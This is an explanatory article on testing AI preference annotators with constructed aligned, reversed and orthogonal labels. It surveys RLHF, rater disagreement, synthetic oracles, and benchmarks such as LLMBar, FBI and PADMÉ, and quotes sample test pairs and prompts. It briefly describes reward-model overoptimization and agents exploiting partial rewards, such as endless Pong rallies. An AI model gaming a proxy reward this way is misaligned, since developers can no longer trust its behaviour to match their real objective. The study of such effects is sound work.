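# Testing AI annotators with constructed aligned and unaligned preference labels

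## What does it mean to test an AI annotator with constructed labels?

An AI annotator is a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these picks to train and rank other language models, and human raters used to make them. Testing an annotator with constructed labels is a way to find out what determines its picks. The tester first chooses a rule, such as "prefer the polite answer", and writes or generates pairs in which one response follows the rule and the other breaks it. The rule determines the correct choice for every pair, so nobody has to judge the responses, and the tester counts how often the annotator makes that choice. The tester can choose a rule that matches the model's existing preferences, one that goes against them, or one on which the model has no particular preference.

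### Preference pairs

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking one of them as preferred. Human raters sometimes also record how strongly they prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, describes early projects that used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Those projects still reduced each rating to a binary choice before training.

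The technique that gives the book its title, usually shortened to RLHF, is the best-known use of such pairs. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally they optimise the first model by reinforcement learning: it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts it towards the kind of response that scores well. The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

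$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ until the labelled winners tend to score above the losers. The formula has no separate term for quality, so if the labels consistently favoured rude replies, the reward model would learn to score rudeness highly, and a model trained on its scores would become ruder too.

Preference pairs are also used to rank finished models. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks them by crowdsourced votes between pairs of responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large set of such votes doesn't show why one text beat another, so it is hard to describe what a model trained on them has learned or why a model ranks where it does.

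### How models took over the labelling

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed that a model could supply some of them. The team set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, and wrote 16 short principles. For each comparison, a language model received a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random, such as choosing the less harmful reply. The model's probabilities for the two letters became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model.

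The list of principles is called a constitution, and an AI annotator instructed to choose according to one is a constitutional annotator. An annotator whose choices are used to evaluate models rather than train them is more commonly called an LLM judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's work, explains that the older method estimates the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, while the newer one uses the probability that an AI system prefers it. The AI's preference is far cheaper to obtain, but it carries any bias or overconfidence of the annotator into the training objective, which is a good reason to find out how the annotator chooses.

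The practice continues. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It is much longer than the 2022 list and gives reasons as well as rules. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train later versions. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-made preference data about as good as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

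### The parts of a test

A test with constructed labels starts from a rule, also called the intended value. The test uses pairs of responses that differ on this rule, and the designer uses the rule to label each pair. The annotator then chooses a response from each pair, and a score compares its choices with the labels.

Lambert gives an example of the construction, though for training data rather than a test. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A developer runs a model on the prompt with and without the condition about the letter, then labels the first poem as preferred without anyone having to read either one. The prompt stored with the pair must include the condition, since the label would make no sense without it. Lambert remarks that the poem written without the condition was also worse in general, so an annotator that ignored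 first letters and chose the better poem would still give the right answer. The two responses should therefore differ on the rule and as little else as possible, although this is hard to arrange.

The usual score is agreement, which Findeis and colleagues define as the percentage of the annotator's choices that are identical to the labels. With $N$ pairs, where $c_i$ is the annotator's choice on pair $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the label:

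$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i = \ell_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the annotator's choice matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. Here is an invented example with five pairs, scored first against the original labels and then against the reversed labels.

| Pair | Original label | Annotator's choice | Match | Reversed label | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes | B | no |
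| 2 | B | B | yes | A | no |
| 3 | A | B | no | B | yes |
| 4 | A | A | yes | B | no |
| 5 | B | B | yes | A | no |

The annotator agrees with 4 of the 5 original labels (80%) and 1 of the 5 reversed labels (20%). The two percentages always add up to 100% as long as the annotator picks one response in every pair and its choices stay the same. An annotator that tossed a coin would average 50% on either version, so 20% means that the choices track the rule fairly well, but in the wrong direction.

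Five pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion, because an annotator guessing at random would get at least four right about 19% of the time. With thirty independent pairs, random guessing would score 80% or better less than 0.1% of the time.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

People call preference labels "aligned" in two easily confused senses. In the first, labels are aligned when they follow a stated objective, regardless of what any particular model favours. Bai and colleagues used such labels to test whether models were fit to give feedback. The researchers wrote conversations that each ended in two possible replies, and ranked the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models picked the better reply in well over 90% of the first 221 comparisons. The team then wrote 217 harder ones, including some in which a reply that is both harmless and helpful ranks above an evasive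 one.

In the other sense, labels are aligned when they match the annotating model's default preferences, the choices it makes when the prompt asks only for the better response. Findeis and colleagues use the word this way, and the names of the three kinds of dataset always use this second sense. In an aligned set, the labels match the model's defaults. In an unaligned set, they oppose the defaults, usually because every label in an aligned set has been reversed. In an orthogonal set, the labels follow a rule that the defaults should neither favour nor oppose, such as preferring cats to dogs. Findeis and colleagues built one set of each kind.

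The two senses often coincide, because developers train models to be truthful, helpful and polite and also state those as objectives. They can differ on length. Earlier studies that Findeis and colleagues cite found that AI annotators lean towards longer responses. If a company wants brief answers and labels its pairs accordingly, its dataset matches the stated objective perfectly but is unaligned for an annotator that prefers longer responses. The term "unaligned" therefore does not describe the quality of the labels.

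The second sense also depends on the model. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that assistants trained on those judgements became evasive. Pairs that favour frank engagement might well be unaligned for a model trained that way and aligned for its successor.

Whether labels count as aligned also depends on the prompt. A default annotator, the usual baseline in these tests, receives no rule and no labelled pairs from the dataset, but it still needs an instruction. The prompt that Findeis and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, asks for the best output and says that the choice "can be subjective". It then gives an example in which a serious definition of an ophthalmologist is preferred to a joke. This nudges the annotator slightly, and a different wording could shift its defaults somewhat.

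### One dataset, two opposite tests

What counts as a good result on a reversed dataset depends on what the tester asks the annotator to do.

In one pair from the data of Findeis and colleagues, a user asks, "Can you help me?" One reply is "Of course! How can I assist you?" The other agrees grudgingly and adds, "don't expect me to jump through hoops for you". The designers' rule favours politeness, so the first reply is labelled as preferred in the original set and the rude one in the reversed set.

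Suppose a tester shows the annotator a batch of labeled pairs from the reversed set and asks it to reproduce the labels. The correct choice on this pair is then the rude reply. An annotator that chooses it has followed the data against its own defaults, so high agreement with the labels counts as success. Findeis and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which a written constitution linked the labels to the annotator's choices.

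A second tester takes the same file, tells the annotator that the objective was politeness, and asks it to find the wrong labels. The annotator should reject this pair's label, because the polite reply should have won. If it sides with the rude reply, it has missed a wrong label, so high agreement with the labels is a failure in this test. Over the whole reversed set, a perfect annotator would agree with 100% of the labels in the first test and 0% in the second.

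An agreement figure on reversed labels is therefore close to meaningless without the instruction that produced it, and it can mislead even with the instruction. For example, an annotator that ignores everything it receives and picks by default scores 0% in both tests. That is total failure in the first test, but it looks flawless in the second because the annotator's defaults happen to match the stated objective. Mixing correct labels in with the reversed ones would catch an annotator that rejects every label, but this one would be caught only if the stated objective conflicted with its defaults.

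### Inferring a rule and applying one

To reproduce labels, an annotator has to infer a rule from labelled examples and then apply it to pairs. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) splits its task in the same way, with models learning from examples how to classify objects. Some models matched human accuracy, but according to the paper, high accuracy alone does not show that a model has induced a logically structured rule, let alone the one that people induce.

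An annotator can fail at either step. In the pair above, the rude reply is more than twice as long as the polite one, so an annotator could infer from the reversed label that it should prefer the longer response. That rule gives the right answer here but the wrong one whenever the rude reply is shorter. Another annotator might correctly infer that the labels favour rudeness, and even write that rule down, yet still choose the polite reply because its training favours politeness. Across a whole dataset, the two could get the same agreement score.

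An annotator may also not be using a rule at all. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests models on text games with hidden rules, found that models that were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for human players. The paper acknowledges that a model may sometimes succeed just by retrieving examples it has already seen. An annotator with labelled pairs in its prompt could likewise find the most similar pair and copy its label.

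Separate measurements help to tell these cases apart. If the tester states the rule in plain words, any shortfall comes from applying it or from the wording. If the tester instead asks the annotator to state the rule, the answer shows what the annotator inferred. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) recommends pairing tests in this way for puzzles about the grammar of languages, because it would show whether a model failed to infer the rule or to apply it. In its experiments, models already had difficulty inferring the rule. Those that could not rely on what they remembered of a language fell back on whichever pattern is most common across languages. An annotator that misses the rule and falls back on its default preferences would be making a similar mistake, although a result about grammar is only a loose guide to preferences.

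Findeis and colleagues' method separates finding the rules behind a set of labels from applying them. One prompt shows a language model the selected and the rejected response and asks for likely rules behind the selection, each in ten words or fewer. After filtering, the surviving rules form a constitution, which another prompt gives to an annotator without the labels. The annotator is told to follow the rules wherever they apply and to choose at random where they do not. A variant for studying individual users also tells the model not to follow its own opinion, which suggests the designers expected its default preferences to affect its choices even when it could see the rules. Since the constitution is ordinary text, a person can read it, and one model can write it for another to use. On reversed labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions that its stronger successor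 GPT-4o had written and could itself follow, which showed that GPT-3.5-Turbo was failing to apply the rules.

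## Why construct the labels instead of collecting them from people?

Comparing an AI annotator's choices with people's shows whether the model could replace human raters on a particular job. It is a poor way to find out what determines the annotator's choices, because nobody knows exactly what determined the people's choices.

Human labels, like the Chatbot Arena votes, record which response won but not why. Suppose a rater prefers a long, confident and correct answer to a short, hesitant and wrong one. Rules favouring truth, length or a confident tone would each explain that choice. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which people favoured assertive or grammatically correct answers over truthful ones. An annotator may therefore agree with such labels because it shares the raters' bias towards confident prose, or disagree with them because it gets the facts right.

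### How often people agree

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) present a method for generating Chinese preference data with language models. To check the labels, they asked three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, to mark each of 300 pairs of responses as a win for one response or a tie. Six language models, including GPT-4, judged the same pairs.

| Human rater | Agreement with the other two people | Agreement with the six models |
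|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7–78.7% | 74.3–79.7% |
| 2 | 78.7–80.0% | 82.9–90.3% |
| 3 | 76.7–80.0% | 80.9–84.9% |

Jin and colleagues note that earlier work commonly reports 60–75% agreement among people, so these students agreed with each other unusually often. Even so, raters 2 and 3 each agreed with all six models more often than with either of the other human raters.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found much less agreement. Their 33 raters, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two raters per pair. They could choose either response or neither, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The two raters made the same choice 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters also scored each response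 separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by these scores matched the rater's direct choice only 60% of the time, so a label depends partly on how the researcher asks for it.

A short calculation shows what this does to a test. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each of two raters finds it with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

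$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.89$$

An annotator that labeled every pair correctly would then score only about 89% against either rater. The tester couldn't tell whether the annotator or the rater caused the 11% disagreement, and an annotator that copied the rater's mistakes would score higher than the perfect one. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such raters would be right about 96% of the time, but voting doesn't correct a bias that all three share.

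### Whether there is a preference to measure

That calculation assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

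The team looked for signs of this in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated language models' responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The team found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain because the team reports 55% in an appendix for about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

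In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 25 of the 44 as cases with no underlying preference, and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. The classification is a matter of judgement, and the cases don't show how common either kind is, because the team selected them for their inconsistency.

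Wording also affected the scores. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent requests in different words, and 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Such errors would average out over many raters if they were random, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that they leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, although the abstract presents the full gap as the effect of filtering. The paper also reports that filtering reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead gives counts from simulated panels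 of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11.

This evidence concerns ratings, and choosing between two responses may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. *PluriHarms* (2026) also notes that its data covers only English prompts and American raters, and no model responses. Still, the problem is probably worst for judgements about values, which many developers want an annotator to make.

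Even if each rater were consistent, two raters could still disagree about the same pair because they interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Having them rate the pair again wouldn't reveal this difference.

### Why agreement between models doesn't settle it

Language models agree with each other more than people do. Across the 15 pairings of models in *TaP*, agreement ran from 89.6% to 96.0%. High agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, because two annotators that always chose the longer response would agree 100% of the time but be right only when the longer response was better.

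Models can easily share mistakes, since developers train them on overlapping text and often by similar methods. Jin and colleagues' procedure may also have raised agreement between the models. They had each model score both responses for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then repeat the scoring with the order swapped, and they picked the winner from the averages. Averaging removes some random variation. The students gave a single overall verdict, so their choices didn't have this benefit.

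Dsouza and Kovatchev found models that agreed with each other but not with people. For language models with at most 8 billion parameters, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two responses and treated the more probable response as preferred. Most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8. The models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and models trained to follow instructions agreed more with their own versions without that training than with the human raters. When asked directly for a preference, the models agreed even less with the human labels.

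These were small models, and the larger ones in *TaP* matched people far better. But agreement between models was high in both studies, so a tester could not have used it alone to tell whether the models matched people well or poorly. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but establishing that requires comparing them with something other than each other.

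### Earlier tests with a known objective

Researchers who trained game-playing and robotic agents faced this problem before anyone used language models as annotators. They solved it by replacing the human rater with a program whose preferences they knew exactly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing the agents the score. A rater watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The agent then learned from a reward model fitted to those choices. In some runs the rater was a person, and in others it was a synthetic oracle, a program that picked whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task.

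The task's own reward was therefore the ground truth, and the team could measure how much of it the trained agent earned. With 700 synthetic labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The team could also measure the effect of human error. On most Atari games, people's labels did about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Knowing the true reward also helped the team see when the reward model had captured only part of the objective. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

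A perfect oracle is easier to learn from than a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, explain that they would have liked to use human feedback, but nobody has access to a person's true reward function. They kept the known reward and gave their simulated teachers specific flaws. If $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the true rewards of two clips, a noisy teacher prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R_1 - R_0)}}$$

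This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added rationality constant $\beta$. The teacher chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches the perfect oracle as $\beta$ grows. Another teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful viewer might. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or declare a tie when the rewards are close. The "mistake" teacher makes the correct choice and then flips it with probability $\epsilon$, which the team set at 10%.

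Because the true reward stayed fixed and each teacher had only one flaw, Lee and colleagues could measure each flaw's effect separately. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with the noisy teacher and the mistake teacher. Skipping pairs or declaring ties helped on the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk. Researchers still use these teachers. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, defines its mistake teacher in the same way.

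The flipping probability connects this work to reversed labels. If an annotator follows the original rule on a share $a$ of pairs, its expected agreement with the flipped labels is

$$a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an annotator that perfectly follows the rule agrees with 90% of the labels. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the labels contain no information about the rule. At $\epsilon = 1$, every label is reversed, which is one way to make an unaligned set. These labels are informative again because they are all wrong in the same way, and a learner with no prior preference should find them as easy to learn from as the originals.

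### Gold reward models

Language models have no game score to serve as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

This let them measure how far optimisation could go before it stopped helping. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from where it started. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

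$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in *B-Pref*). The curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, even while the proxy's score keeps going up. When the researchers varied the size of the proxy, $\alpha$ could stay constant and $\beta$ changed smoothly, so they could predict the peak. With human raters, they would have needed fresh judgements at every stage of training. The approach remains a reference point: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the study its closest empirical antecedent.

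The researchers only needed the gold model's preferences to stay fixed, so the model didn't have to be right about quality. Other simulations tried to imitate people more closely. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator, used language models as raters and added random noise to their choices. Researchers treated the simulated raters' preferences as the truth, so they could compare training methods without paying for human labels each time. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trained a reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons and turned its scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities. The reward model matched about 75% of the human labels in the evaluation data. The paper says its simulator represents a pool of raters, because one person is unlikely to answer the same question inconsistently. The "Hello" ratings are a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for scores.

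*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. This doesn't help when testing an AI annotator, because the reference judgments also come from an AI annotator.

### Why the labels should oppose the model's defaults

The agents trained by Christiano and colleagues started out behaving randomly. If one ended up earning a high reward, it must have learned to do so from the labels. A language model, however, has default preferences before it sees any labels.

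Aligned labels are therefore a weak test, because an annotator can ignore the examples, choose by default and still score well. Suppose its defaults match 27 of 30 aligned labels. An annotator that learned the rule perfectly would match all 30, which is only three more, and that difference could easily be luck. If the tester reverses the labels, the defaults match only three, so an annotator that learned the reversed rule perfectly would match 27 more.

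Labels collected from people may closely match the preferences that models were trained on, which leaves a new method little room to improve on the default annotator. Findeis and colleagues expected this of the human-annotated dataset they tested, so they looked for an improvement on a reversed copy of it. A tester can reverse human labels in this way, but still won't know the reason behind each choice.

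Reversed labels aren't sufficient by themselves, because an annotator could do well on them by choosing the opposite of whatever it would normally prefer. An orthogonal set makes this strategy useless. In the ideal case, with defaults that match every aligned label and have no bearing on the orthogonal ones, the scores would look like this:

| What the annotator does | Aligned | Unaligned | Orthogonal |
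|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its defaults | 100% | 0% | about 50% |
| Reverses its defaults | 0% | 100% | about 50% |
| Learns and applies the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real annotators fall somewhere between these rows. Findeis and colleagues expect most practical uses to lie between the aligned and unaligned extremes, with datasets whose labels match the model's defaults on some pairs and oppose them on others.

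### The price of a known rule

A high score on constructed labels doesn't show whether anyone holds the designer's rule. Few people want useless or rude answers, and probably nobody judges a chatbot by whether it prefers lemon ice cream to raspberry.

Simulated raters have always had this limitation. Christiano and colleagues point out that their method is useful precisely when no reward function exists. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips using their own judgements as feedback, and had no true reward to score the result. People also sometimes gave better guidance than the official objective. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour clips where the robot stood upright. The task's reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

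Adding flaws to a simulated rater doesn't remove the limitation, because the designer has to choose the flaws too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teachers may all fail to match real human behaviour exactly. A person who rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 might not be following a fixed rule with random error added, and a test with constructed labels can't show how an AI annotator should treat that person's choices.

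## How are the datasets built, and how are their labels checked?

For each chosen rule, Findeis and colleagues used one prompt to have GPT-3.5-Turbo write responses that follow the rule and another to have it write responses that break it, then paired the results. Each of their datasets has thirty pairs, ten for each of three rules.

### Two prompts and one neutral question

The two prompts would reveal the rule to the annotator, so the researchers replaced both with a single question that either response could plausibly answer.

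| Rule | Prompt for the preferred response | Prompt for the other response | Question stored in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful over false | "What is the capital of the US?" | "Give me a made-up reason why Paris is the capital of the US" | "What is the capital of the US?" |
| Helpful over useless | Name one interesting UK destination | "Why is it good to travel?", with no destination names allowed | What would be an interesting UK destination? |
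| Polite over impolite | "Can you help me?" | How would somebody reply "rudely and lazily" to a request for help? | "Can you help me?" |
| Cats over dogs | A funny story about a person and their cat | The same, with a dog | A funny story about a person and their pet |
| Green over blue | A reason to pick a green t-shirt | The same, with a blue one | Should I pick the blue t-shirt or the green one? |
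| Lemon over raspberry | A reason to pick lemon ice cream | The same, with raspberry | Which ice cream flavour should I pick? |

The top three rules make up the aligned set, and the bottom three make up the orthogonal set. Nearly all the prompts also set a length limit of five sentences for the pet stories and one sentence for everything else.

In the orthogonal set, the two prompts for each rule differ by a single word. This works well in the published example, where the cat story and the dog story are both five sentences and about 100 words long. The cat breaks plates in a kitchen while the dog chases a squirrel in a park, but such details should change from pair to pair, whereas the animal always matches the label.

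The paired prompts for the aligned set differ in more than the rule being tested. The "useless" travel response answers a different question, so an annotator could reject it for being off topic without assessing helpfulness. The false answer about Paris has to include a reason, while the true answer only has to name a city, so the false one is probably longer. Only the rude reply had a length limit, yet it is longer than the polite one in the published example. An annotator that always chose the shorter response would label that pair correctly, and might well do the same for many others.

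All ten pairs for a rule also share one question, so "prefer the response that names Washington" should fit the truthfulness pairs about as well as "prefer the truthful response". Sharing a question also means the thirty pairs aren't independent, since an annotator that gets one of the Washington pairs right will probably get all ten right. The researchers' code varies the prompts somewhat to make the responses more diverse, but the subject stays the same.

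The builder has to test whether the orthogonal set is really orthogonal by running a default annotator on the pairs, and should look at the results for each rule separately. Suppose a model always prefers cats, always prefers blue and has no preference about ice cream. It might match all ten cat labels, none of the ten colour labels and about five of the ten ice cream labels. Its overall agreement would be about 50%, which looks orthogonal even though the model has strong preferences on two of the three rules.

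### Reversing the labels

Swapping every label in the aligned set produces the unaligned set without collecting more data. Because both sets contain the same text, a difference in scores can't come from one set having harder questions or longer answers.

However, reversing the labels doesn't remove accidental cues such as length. When the polite reply is shorter, the reversed label favors the longer, less polite reply, which goes against a model's preference for politeness but matches any preference for longer responses.

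Findeis and colleagues took their human labels from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for ranking models, in which four people judged each of 648 pairs. They used the majority vote as the aligned label, breaking ties at random, and reversed it to get the unaligned label. For each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs to derive a constitution and another 65 to test it. With the synthetic sets, which have thirty pairs each, they derived and tested the constitution on the same pairs.

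With four annotators per pair, ties could be common. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite 66% agreement between people for AlpacaFarm, a dataset from the same research group as AlpacaEval. Suppose the same figure holds here, and each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability $p$. Then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.66$, which gives $p(1-p) = 0.17$, and the chance of a two–two split is

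$$6p^2(1-p)^2 = 6 \times 0.17^2 \approx 0.17$$

About one label in six would then be a tie broken at random. No annotator can predict those labels, reversed or not, so even one that reproduced every real majority would score only about 91%. If some pairs are harder than others, the share of ties would be higher.

### Pairs with a checkable answer

Zeng and colleagues thought agreement of around 66% was too low for choosing between annotators. Their dataset, LLMBar, contains only pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers examined all 419 pairs themselves, and experts agreed on 94% of the labels.

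For 100 of the pairs, the researchers took examples from existing preference datasets and edited or discarded any that had no objectively better response. They designed the other 319 to mislead an AI annotator. To build the largest group of these, with 134 pairs, they took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one that asks for something different. One response in each pair is a fairly weak model's answer to the original instruction. The other is an existing answer to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. This second response is more polished, but only the first does what the user asked.

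The losing travel response of Findeis and colleagues also answers the wrong question, but it isn't especially appealing. LLMBar's losing responses are more polished, so an annotator that judges by general quality will often choose them. This makes LLMBar a better test of whether the annotator applies the criterion.

To find the hardest pairs, Zeng and colleagues had four annotators based on ChatGPT judge each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight choices. They discarded the pair if most of the choices were correct, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. GPT-4 with a simple prompt then scored 93.5% on the 100 ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the misleading ones. Annotators based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because the filter had removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT got right. Annotators based on LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon also did worse than chance,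 which is more informative because neither model took part in the filtering.

Another way to get a checkable answer is to start with a good response and damage it. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) does this in a dataset called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers, adding one of 22 kinds of fault each time. It might change 1987 to 1887, misspell a word, use the wrong unit, or give the wrong final result after a correct calculation. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so topic and style can't explain a preference between them, though length sometimes can when the fault is leaving out a fact or doing less than the user asked.

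The model sometimes introduced the wrong kind of fault, or described a fault it had not made. Students therefore compared each damaged answer with the original and kept it only if it deserved a lower score, which left 1,884 damaged answers. The dataset also has 516 controls, in which the answer has changed but deserves the same score. Some are failed attempts at damage, and others are paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked a sample of the paraphrases. Without the controls, an evaluator that marks down any edited answer would appear to be very good at finding faults.

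The five models that Doddapaneni and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, missed more than half of the faults on average. Some described the fault correctly in their explanation but left the score unchanged. This method suits errors confined to one part of a reply, but it would be harder to use for a value such as politeness, which depends on the wording of the whole reply.

### Choices with no wrong answer

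Reversing labels for truthfulness or politeness produces such odd results because one side is obviously worse. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around values that reasonable people disagree on. Their Value Conflict Dilemma set covers four pairs: risk-taking or risk aversion, competition or collaboration, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical decisions.

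GPT-4o wrote each scenario, its two to five options, and a label saying which value each option reflects. Its instructions were to write realistic situations in which every option is reasonable, and not to name the value in the question. Every scenario has options for both values, so a tester can ask for the risk-taking choice and then the risk-averse one on the same scenario. This gives opposite labels without making anyone defend a false or rude answer.

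A model may favour one side of a value pair even when the options are balanced. Wang and colleagues told three small models which value to follow and asked them to pick one matching option. Before any extra training, the models were right 48–58% of the time for one side of the value pairs and 55–74% for the other, and all three did better on the same side. The models may have leaned towards the values on that side, although the number of options on each side could also have contributed.

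Annotators judged whether each option's label was correct in 200 scenarios. They confirmed 98.29% of the labels, and agreement between annotators was 97.23%. These figures are probably too high, because the annotators could see each label while they judged it. When an option could reflect either value, it is easy to accept the label given. Hiding the labels and asking annotators which value each option reflects would be a much stronger check and would take little extra work.

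### PADMÉ: labels from steered agents

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, apply the two-prompt idea to whole conversations and do check the labels blind. They work at Uniphore, a company that wanted to know which models it could trust to evaluate AI agents. The agents here are customer-service systems that talk to a user, played by a second language model, and call tools, for example to rebook a flight.

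The team started from 375 tasks in an existing benchmark, τ³-bench, that cover airlines, banking, retail and telecoms. They combined each task with three criteria (friendliness, communication clarity and task resolution), which gave 1,125 combinations. For each combination, a model wrote instructions that would make the agent good, ok or bad on the criterion. The instruction for bad friendliness tells the agent to be actively cold and dismissive, because leaving out the warmth might produce too small a difference. The same agent then did the task twice, with a different instruction each time, and the conversation with the better instruction got the preferred label.

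The instructions weren't allowed to mention the customer's name or booking. That would have given the agent information it should have got from the conversation, and the two instructions might have differed in how much they revealed. The instructions also weren't allowed to assume how the task should end or dictate the agent's words.

An instruction to be unclear doesn't guarantee an unclear conversation, so two models then filtered the pairs. Each model saw the criterion and both conversations in random order, but not the instructions, and chose the better conversation. The team kept a pair only if both models chose the conversation with the preferred label. Otherwise, the team ran the agent again, up to twice.

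| Attempt | Pairs generated | Rejected by filter 1 | Rejected by filter 2 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,125 | 266 | 89 | 770 |
| Second | 355 | 146 | 48 | 161 |
| Third | 193 | 100 | 24 | 69 |
| Total | 1,673 | 512 | 161 | 1,000 |

The team filled 1,000 of the 1,125 cells, or 89%, but threw away 40% of the pairs they generated. The whole process cost $23.63.

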